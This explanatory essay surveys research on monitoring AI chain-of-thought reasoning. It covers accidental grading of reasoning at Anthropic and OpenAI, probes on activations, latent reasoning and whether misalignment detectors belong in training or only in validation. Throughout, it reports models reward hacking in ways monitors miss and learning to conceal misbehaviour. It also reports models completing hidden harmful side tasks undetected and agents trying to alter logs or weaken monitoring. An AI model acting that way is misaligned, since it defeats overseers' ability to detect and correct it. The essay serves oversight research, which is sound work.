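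A CoT can also contribute to a hack that a monitor doesn't recognise. Yan and Hewitt gave CoTs from the word-limit task to the original, untrained model and had it write the answers. The model exceeded the limit about as often with ordinary CoTs as with CoTs that stated the goal of exceeding it, which came from a different training method. The ordinary CoTs listed many topics to cover, which looked like conscientious planning but led to long answers.

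The failure does not require an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitorability score fell for two of the models and rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose CoTs listed more topics.

These results look very different from Baker and colleagues' ordinary training run, where the reward also depended only on the output but the monitor caught nearly every cheat. The kind of hack probably explains much of the difference. Editing a test file is a separate action that a model tends to plan in its written reasoning, whereas writing too much or favouring one company's responses can become a habit without any planning. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity, but the models, prompts and monitors also differed, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of hack under the same conditions.

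Developers can also put pressure on the CoT through human raters. Korbak and colleagues note that if raters see the reasoning alongside the answer, the reasoning may influence their preferences. A reward model trained on those preferences then carries the influence into training, even if it receives no CoT itself. Yan and Hewitt also list accidental grading of reasoning as a concern.

Even when developers use a monitor only to find bugs, training can come to favour the exploits it misses. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find flaws in their training tasks, which they then fixed. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 exploitable flaws and the developers fix those. The model can exploit the remaining five without alerting the monitor, and further training can reinforce that behaviour. Baker and colleagues have found no evidence of this so far, and expect the pressure to be much weaker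 than that from training against the monitor.

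## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward during reinforcement learning, but both have disclosed that some of it was included by mistake. The share of training in which a grader had access to the reasoning is only an upper limit on the share that put pressure on the reasoning, because a grader may not use everything it receives.

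### Four disclosures about Claude

The first case resulted from unclear priorities rather than a bug. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that training had probably discouraged the model and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such training, and internal miscommunications about it emerged only when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked questions.

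According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that this might be wrong, and revised parts of its report.

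The pressure mattered because Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide a deceptive motive without first reasoning in writing about how to hide it. METR objected that reinforcement learning could teach a model not to mention such motives, which would require no planning by the model. Anthropic also pointed out that mentions of reward hacking in the CoT had fallen at the same rate as hacks in the code. It expected mentions to fall faster if a model were learning to conceal its hacks. METR did not find that expectation obvious, but it still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

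Anthropic then moved away from putting such pressure on the CoT, but software errors still exposed the CoT to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, reported a small error. In April, Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger one that had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the February figure for Opus 4.6 was incomplete. Both documents describe the extent of the errors but not how Anthropic found them.

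The table also includes two later models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported the figure for Opus 4.8, while the one for Opus 4.7 comes from a reader's comment on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. An episode is one attempt at a training task.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Tasks affected |
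|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Less than 0.01%, disproportionately late in training | Simulated users asking for long reports on topics related to misuse |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | Operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a few science and engineering environments |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | |
| Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% | |

### Whether the exposure changed Claude's reasoning

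Readers of the Redwood post disagreed about whether the larger error had created any pressure. One commenter argued that in office work or computer use, the reward depends on whether the model completed the task, so its thoughts would make no difference. Others replied that a reward model might well penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if it mainly checked completion. Anthropic's account supports the second view. Anthropic reports that the code with access to the CoT sometimes included preference models, which judge an attempt more broadly than a test of the final result does, and that this would have supervised the reasoning to some extent.

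Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected Mythos Preview, but it considers some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets plausible. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor. In attempts with long CoTs, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. In the same test, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. These changes are consistent with an effect of exposed reasoning, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways.

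Anthropic looked directly for damage in Opus 4.8. It asked the model to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain keyword, while answering difficult questions. A model that can do this easily could also leave out what a monitor needs, so it is reassuring that Opus 4.8 was among the worst of the Claude models at it. In a second test, a language model checked how often the reasoning behind correct answers to maths and physics questions contained a known solution method. Opus 4.8 did about as well as other recent Claude models.

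A third test looked for information hidden in the wording. Anthropic retrained the base model on reasoning from Opus 4.8 and, separately, on paraphrases of that reasoning. Both versions did about equally well at maths, so the original wording probably contained no useful hidden code that paraphrasing removed. The test gives little evidence about omission, however. If a CoT never mentions cheating, its paraphrase won't either, and a model solving a maths problem rarely has anything to leave out.

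Comparing the models gives some evidence that exposure was not the main influence. Their ability to control their reasoning peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and fell in the next two releases, even though Opus 4.7, the first of the two, had almost as much exposure as Mythos Preview. When exposure then dropped from 7.8% to 0.1%, success at the hidden side tasks barely changed. This is consistent with the errors having had little effect, but also with lasting damage that later models inherited.

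A new Claude model could inherit the effects of this pressure because Anthropic begins training with supervised learning on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models learned from earlier ones in turn, and Anthropic notes that the chain goes back to models with some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Fixing the reward code therefore removes the pressure from new training, but the new model may still imitate examples shaped by it.

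### OpenAI's scan and damage tests

OpenAI found its own errors by building a system that automatically detects training on the CoT and running it on past training runs. It published the results in May 2026 as *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. According to *Understanding the Recent AI Grading Issues at OpenAI* (Miller, 2026), the errors affected several models, including GPT-5.4, and involved less than 3.8% of the training samples in the most affected models.

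OpenAI had shown Redwood Research a draft, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives more detail. The graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores, which helped determine the reward. GPT-5.4 Thinking's training used an affected grader in 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI tested whether the CoT had influenced the scores by comparing graders that could read it with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the CoT but had slightly different prompts. The test therefore detected no effect of access to the CoT beyond that of a small change in wording.

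OpenAI also measured monitorability over the affected stages of training, using a score from its earlier research, and found it fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it reran the training and saw no effect on the score. The evidence for GPT-5.4 Thinking is weaker because OpenAI did not rerun that model's training to see what the score would have been without the error.

OpenAI also tested how much grading of the CoT it takes to change the reasoning. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the amounts tested did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

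### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the error would otherwise have caused. The tests make a large effect on monitorability unlikely. The remaining concern is about a rare but very important kind of statement.

Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions in its CoT that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only then. That would be 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the review mistakenly says 150 in a million). The two kinds of grader would still agree on almost all attempts. Over a long training run, however, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

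OpenAI may already know that this did not happen, since someone reading the transcripts would probably have noticed such statements. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

The comparison between graders also has limited precision. If two graders without the CoT disagree in 3% of cases merely because of their prompts, a further 1% of disagreement due to the CoT would be hard to see. Whether 1% is a lot depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood's reviewer guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens. The affected amount would then be at most

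1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 150,000 attempts. Marks and colleagues saw spillover after only 10,000 attempts, though on a single task. The reviewer thinks the amount of affected training could exceed the total training in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines.

OpenAI's own experiments partly address this. They applied more pressure than the released models received, and several properties of the CoT did not change. But properties may change at different speeds. A model might learn to leave out a few incriminating sentences while still sounding just as confident, so Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated with statements about misaligned goals.

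Even in Redwood's scenario, a monitor would keep much of its value. A model that has learned not to mention its goals would probably still write down a plan for a complicated harmful action, and the monitor could catch that. Developers would mainly lose an early warning that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its transcripts might also learn not to mention theirs.

The evidence is also more reassuring to readers who trust OpenAI. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post, but some claims still rest on unpublished evidence. The reviewer writes that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was selecting evidence in its own favour.

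### Checking for exposure before training

Developers can test a reward directly for dependence on the reasoning. They take a finished transcript, change only the CoT, and compute the reward again. If z is the original reasoning, z′ the changed version and y everything else in the transcript, the test compares

R(z, y) with R(z′, y)

Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 0.8. A developer then adds the sentence "I will copy the expected outputs" to the CoT, without changing the actions or the answer, and the reward falls to 0.3. The reward must then depend on the CoT. Redwood Research suggests running this test on random transcripts at scale.

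Many graders give slightly different scores each time, so developers also need to grade the unchanged transcript repeatedly and look for differences beyond this noise. A weak dependence on the CoT can take many scores to detect. Suppose the CoT shifts a score by one point on a ten-point scale in 1% of cases, always in the same direction, and repeated scores for the same transcript have a standard deviation of one point. The average shift is then 0.01 points, and it takes about 80,000 pairs of scores for that to be two standard errors from zero.

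Comparing rewards before and after a change to the CoT can reveal that the grader has access to it only if the grader might react to that change. A grader that penalises only admissions of cheating will give a paraphrase of innocent reasoning the same score as the original. Planting a unique string in the CoT and searching for it in the grader's input reveals access even when the score doesn't change. However, the search can't show whether access affected the reward, which comparing rewards can.

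A simpler check is to read a random sample of the inputs that the graders receive. If a share p of the episodes exposes the CoT, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the incidents, assuming that the person reading the sample recognises every exposure.

| Share exposed | Example | Chance of catching it with 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
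|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.8 | 9.5% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Smaller error in Opus 4.6, at most | 1.0% | About 30,000 |

Checking a hundred samples would almost certainly have caught the largest error but missed the smallest. However, these errors tend to cluster, as they did in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If a faulty training environment exposes the CoT in every episode, checking one episode from each environment will find the fault, however rarely training uses that environment. This check also works before training starts, when developers may not yet have a representative sample of episodes. Redwood adds that some audits should focus on the end of training, where even a few faulty episodes might have more influence.

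Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It acknowledges speculating about how Anthropic works internally. Redwood mainly criticizes the fact that the mistake happened more than once. It warns that developers who cannot reliably keep the CoT out of the reward may make similar mistakes when models are more dangerous and AI systems do more of the development. The much lower share in Opus 4.8 suggests that Anthropic's controls have improved, though they did not stop every error.

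Redwood also thanked Anthropic for disclosing the errors, which outsiders could not otherwise have examined. It did not consider them typical of the company's safety work, because Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on the CoT. The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI soon disclosed that it had also graded reasoning by accident. This shows that outsiders can tell little about such errors until a developer looks for them and reports what it finds.

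Both of Redwood's posts suggest that accidental grading may not be the largest influence on what models write. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, mainly because of spillover. Claude sometimes thinks in its answers, where the reward applies, and doesn't sharply separate its answers from its reasoning. In its review of the OpenAI incident, Redwood also warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading, because spillover and training on older models' outputs could reduce monitorability more.

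## Signals that fade when nothing is trained against them

A chain of thought can become less useful as evidence even if no grader ever sees it. Ordinary training rewards a model for correct predictions or answers, not for staying readable, so the evidence a monitor relies on may weaken while the rest of the model improves. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tracked one such signal while language models were trained only to predict text.

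### Finding errors that the output hides

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose its top choice has a probability of 0.9 in two places but is correct only in the first. The loss there is 0.11. In the second place, the correct token had a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.3. Carmichael tested whether a probe on the activations could tell such cases apart, even though the model looks equally confident in both.

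Carmichael first fitted a regression that predicts a token's loss from the model's confidence (the probability of its top choice) and the overall size of its activations. He then labelled each token by whether its loss was above or below this prediction, and trained a linear probe to recognise the label. The measure is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation size. A value of 0 means that the probe adds no information about the loss beyond those two quantities.

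This correction removed 60% of the signal on average across 14 models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Most of what an ordinary probe seems to detect about a model's errors is therefore already visible in the output. A stricter version of the measure also removes what a small neural network can predict about the loss from the last layer.

### Two models that began alike

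Pythia is a suite of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text with the same type of optimiser. In six of them, the corrected correlation is between 0.21 and 0.38. In the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, it is only about 0.10, whichever layer the probe reads. These are the only two models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the units that combine information from different positions in the text. A second version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, also had a correlation of 0.10.

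Carmichael then fitted new probes to saved checkpoints of the 1.4-billion model and the 1-billion model, whose activations have the same width. *Perplexity* in the table is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, attention heads | 16, 8 | 24, 16 |
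| Corrected correlation at step 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Around step 16,000 | Below 0.15 | Below 0.15 |
| At the end, step 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.106 |
| Stricter measure, step 256 → end | 0.079 → 0.120 | 0.065 → 0.003 |
| Perplexity at the end | 20.6 | 18.4 |

Perplexity fell throughout in both models, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement while the larger model lost the signal. A single test partway through would also have been misleading. At step 16,000 both models seemed to have lost the signal, but the smaller one recovered it by step 32,000. The larger one recovered it briefly at step 64,000 and then lost it again.

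Unlike the background in the bird classifier, the signal does not seem to have moved into a nonlinear code. On test data from the 1.4-billion model, a small nonlinear probe reached 0.17, compared with 0.13 for a linear one.

### Architecture, training recipe or chance

The Pythia models are weak evidence for Carmichael's conclusion that architecture determines whether training preserves the signal. Their depth and number of heads change together, and their learning rate and batch size also vary with model size. The seven random seeds behind each figure are for the probe rather than the language model.

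The statistical test is also unconvincing unless someone had singled out the configuration with 24 layers and 16 heads beforehand. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, the pair with this configuration shows the largest gap from the rest, which gives a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. But the two lowest-scoring models will always show the largest gap. A more informative test is how often the two lowest-scoring models would share both their number of layers and their number of heads by chance. Two of the 28 pairs do, since the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also match, so the probability is 1/14, or about 7%.

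Comparisons with other model families also point to the training recipe. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet they score 0.313 and 0.093. The signal doesn't generally fade with size either. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints do support the narrower conclusion that a readable signal can form and then vanish under training that never penalised it.

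Random drift is probably not the cause. The drift that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed rotates a representation, and Carmichael fitted a new probe at every checkpoint, which would have followed the rotation. Training on the prediction loss may instead have moved the signal into the output. If a middle layer contains information about a likely error that the output doesn't reflect, the model can lower its loss by becoming less confident on those tokens. The middle layer's signal then adds nothing to what the output already shows, and the corrected correlation falls. This would be harmless, because anyone can read the output. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since the larger Pythia models kept the signal.

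### Doing without written steps

Carmichael's signal concerns errors in predicting the next token, which are very different from deception or cheating. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines two abilities that could make a model's chain of thought less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and *controllability*, the ability to control what the written reasoning contains.

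Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that lower perplexity after pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, as do some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

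The finding about perplexity is awkward because pretraining is meant to lower it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of everything else that improves alongside it, but a developer who wants a better base model will usually get all of these improvements together.

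Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer has to write down any calculation that takes more successive steps than its layers can perform. A looped transformer can do longer calculations without writing them down, because it runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If 60 layers run four times, the model can perform 240 successive steps per token instead of 60. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

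In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured how far this ability now extends. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the models tested. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took.

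A jump from 6 to 40 minutes doesn't mean that Astra could silently plan any 40-minute act of sabotage. A competition problem states everything the solver needs, while sabotage may depend on facts that the model has to discover and keep track of along the way. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But there are now fewer tasks for which a developer can assume that the model must write out its reasoning.

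In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and examined five sources of evidence about AI systems, including behaviour, written reasoning and activations. It concluded that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to weaken without effective intervention. In its summary of the report, AISI counted more than twenty ways this could happen, but judged that existing techniques largely worked for the models of the time. By December, the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

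### Control over what gets written

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports tests of 13 models on over 13,000 tasks, which combined questions from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The rate at which models followed the instruction in their chain of thought ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

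Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. Prompts found by automatic search also improved control, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

In December, AISI reported that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This is consistent with OpenAI's March result that most models failed nearly always, because a model can improve a good deal on a low success rate and still fail most of the time. Both found that control is harder over longer text.

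Length may not remain much of an obstacle to controlling reasoning, however. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of keeping a forbidden subject out of each 100 words of reasoning, independent of the rest. It then has only a 13% chance of keeping the subject out of 20,000 words. Raising the chance per 100 words to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 82%. A small improvement in control could therefore turn a reassuring score into a worrying one within one generation of models.

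The studies seem to disagree about how reinforcement learning affects controllability. In March, OpenAI found that the controllability of OLMo-3-7B fell by more than a factor of ten during one training run. In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The OLMo run started from a base model and trained only on maths, so it never rewarded the model for following instructions about style or content. A run that includes many tasks with detailed instructions could teach a model to obey them in its reasoning too. If that is the reason, controllability drifts up or down depending on the training tasks, and in the OLMo run it happened to drift in the direction that helps the monitor. Training the same model on both kinds of task would test this.

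All these tests measure whether a model can follow an open instruction, but monitoring has to catch models that hide something without being asked. AISI gives no figures on how often that happens. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. But it also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs or weaken the monitoring of internal work, they said so openly in their reasoning, and that METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

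### Scores from the monitor itself

Neither ability directly measures whether a monitor succeeds. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's earlier score, does measure this, by multiplying the share of cases the monitor catches by the share of other attempts it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other attempts scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging by coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

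This measure does not depend on how common the behaviour is, unlike many others. A monitor that catches 99% of cheating and clears 99% of honest attempts scores 0.98 whether cheating occurs in 1% or 50% of attempts, even though half of its alarms are false at the 1% rate. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare models that misbehave at very different rates.

The tests establish what really happened in three ways:

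- Researchers change the prompt and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In one test they tell the model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and some chains of thought then openly plan a wrong answer.
- They choose maths and physics problems with only a few known solution methods and look for one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
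- They set coding tasks that are impossible, so that passing the tests proves the model cheated.

Guan and colleagues found that most frontier models were fairly monitorable, and that reading the reasoning alone worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Monitorability was generally low when the chain of thought was short and higher when it was longer. A developer could therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would be similarly capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power.

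These results are compatible with the later ones about unwritten reasoning. The finding on length comes from varying how much a model reasons, so it describes what a developer gains by having today's model write more. It doesn't imply that the next model will need to write as much for the same task. If monitors do poorly on short reasoning, there is reason to expect lower scores as models become able to do more without writing.

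GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability is evidence of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the drop as less incriminating information in the model's reasoning about its misbehaviour. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, according to 凤凰网. The generally good scores of 2025 accurately described the models that Guan and colleagues tested, but they are no longer a good guide to the best models.

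This decline is consistent with their finding that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. Reinforcement learning could leave a model about as monitorable as before, while changes in pretraining and architecture make each new model less monitorable to begin with. The decline is also consistent with the early gains that Xiong and colleagues found. They studied the stage that turns a base model into a reasoning model, when the model is still learning to write out its reasoning, and a gain at that stage does not predict what happens as models come to need written reasoning less.

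### A hint recovered from the activations

If the readable text disappears altogether, a developer can still probe the activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on models with *latent reasoning*, which feed their final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into words. They used Llama-3.2-1B as the base model and two latent methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, which learn by imitating written reasoning.

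Each question came with a correct hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor received only the attempt with the hint, so it could not use the answer's correctness to determine whether the model had relied on the hint. Some of the models hardly used hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all of them to use them.

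The table gives the AUROC of a probe that reads the activations at the answer. The new datasets contain questions of the same general type from a different source.

| How the model reasons | Maths | Maths, new dataset | General questions | General questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| In writing | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent, CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
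| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In maths, hiding the reasoning only slightly reduced the probe's performance. On general questions, the probe also worked on familiar data, but on the new dataset it did barely better than guessing for SIM-CoT.

Written reasoning helped a monitor mainly in maths, where the model's answer disagreed with the last step of its calculation in 79% of the cases that relied on the hint and 4% of the others. For general questions, a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option, so the answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the hint-reliant cases, compared with 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other questions, which forces a mismatch, the AUROC of a monitor reading the text rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

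This is good evidence that activations can still reveal a behaviour after the text has gone, but it doesn't offset the decline that AISI and OpenAI report. The probe was trained on labelled examples of the exact behaviour it detects, whereas a reader of the chain of thought can notice misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, as when GPT-4o caught a model decompiling a leftover file to find the solution. Carmichael's results also suggest that some of what the probe finds may not be hidden information, because the AUROC for hints includes anything revealed by the model's confidence in its answer. In that case the probe would be just as useful to a developer, but it would be weaker evidence that the activations contain more information than the output. The models were also small, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether latent reasoning would still reveal the use of hints after reinforcement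 learning.

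## Methods for closing the gap

A developer with a working detector for deception or cheating can use it to train the model or keep it for checking the finished model. Training with the detector can make the later check unreliable, because a model that has learned to evade the detector in training will also pass the check.

### Training on a detector

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that optimising against a detector of misaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for misaligned ones that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". He wants developers to train only on outputs, because they need the other signals to detect misbehaviour.

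Training against a monitor can push a model to hide bad behaviour, as when OpenAI's coding model learned to cheat without alerting its chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor. But the existence of this pressure doesn't establish how much of the training's effect is better behaviour and how much is better hiding. On Countdown, nearly all of it was better behaviour, even in the runs after which the original probe no longer worked. Training only on outputs isn't a safe alternative either, since it can teach a model to mislead its raters and can change the CoT.

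Neel Nanda, who worked on the programming experiments with probes, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. He also suggests that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as training it not to behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

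Nanda expects the result to depend on what else the model could learn. Suppose giving up a behaviour lowers the reward by 0.1, while evading the detector lowers it by 0.3 because evasion makes the answers worse. Training then favours giving up the behaviour. If giving it up lowers the reward by 0.5 instead, training favours evasion. This fits the bird classifier and Countdown, where the model had a good alternative, and the coding tasks, where honest attempts often failed. However, developers rarely know either reduction beforehand, and evasion probably lowers the reward less as models become more capable.

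A commenter under Nanda's post guesses that using a probe's score as a reward would teach a model to evade many probes, while sending a gradient through the probe would break only that one. The Countdown results don't support this, since refitted probes worked equally well after both kinds of training. But all of those probes were linear and detected the same behaviour. Nanda lists the effect of such training on other interpretability tools as an open question.

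Goodfire is more optimistic, though it is developing such training methods and so has an interest in the answer. The guiding principle in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* is not to fight backpropagation. A model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate will get better at maths but also start talking like a pirate. Removing the pirate direction from each update fails because the model relearns pirate talk along other directions, as happened with the deleted background. A method therefore has to leave the model some other way to reduce its loss. The essay's main evidence is the hallucination experiment with a frozen scoring copy, in which the probe still worked on the trained model. That is one success on one behaviour, and the long runs on harmful answers show that a model can also learn to write useless text that a frozen copy scores well.

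A more ambitious design would prevent the reward from training the part of the system that the detector reads. The human brain may work roughly like this. People can believe something without wanting it, and beliefs and desires seem to change by different processes. The pleasure of seeing a friend happy changes what someone wants, but it doesn't directly change their ability to recognise happiness. If an AI system had a separate part for beliefs that learned only by predicting the world, a detector could read that part while the detector's score trained only the desires. The system could then lower its average penalty only by choosing high-scoring plans less often, not by making the same plan score lower.

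This design removes the direct pressure on the detector but not the incentive to evade it. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and the detector recognises only one. No gradient creates the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward makes the system more likely to use it again. A partly hidden plan may earn part of the reward, so training can also improve it step by step. Language models have no separate part for beliefs, so for them the design is still a research idea and not yet a method.

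### Holding a detector back

Developers can instead train without the detector, run it on the finished model and discard any model that fails. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are misaligned, and the detector catches 90 of those with no false alarms. Discarding the 90 leaves 10 misaligned models among 910, or about 1.1%. Running the detector again won't help, because it can't find any of those 10.

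If the developers instead train the 90 against the detector until they pass, the result depends on how many truly improve.

| What happens to the 90 models | Misaligned models left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers discard them | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |
| Training corrects all of them | 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Training corrects half, and half learn to evade | 55 of 1,000 | 5.5% |
| All learn to evade | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

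To do as well as discarding, training would have to correct about 99% of them.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, considers a case where only one training idea in ten produces an aligned model, and a misalignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If misaligned models can easily learn to pass, adding the test to the loss probably leaves the chance of alignment at 10%. Discarding the models that fail raises it to 50%, because 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass out of every 1,000. He compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a phrase works fairly well, but putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for the translation doesn't, because people who don't speak French will look it up.

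A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on the test may also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule gives

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

In MacDermott's case this is 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even odds. Now suppose that training on the test from an early stage, when the model is too weak to fool it, raises the share of aligned models to 60%, but every model then passes. Passing no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, but the odds that a model is aligned are now 1.5:1, and the developers discard nothing. So discarding isn't always better than training on the test. But nobody has shown a detector that improves the starting odds this much, and in the example with 1,000 models the odds would have to rise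 from 9:1 to 90:1.

Discarding models that fail is also expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so developers would need between five and six training runs on average to get one. At the reply's hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run, a company would be unlikely to discard several. The runs also aren't independent. If all the training ideas rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may all fail, and each failure is then evidence against the remaining ideas.

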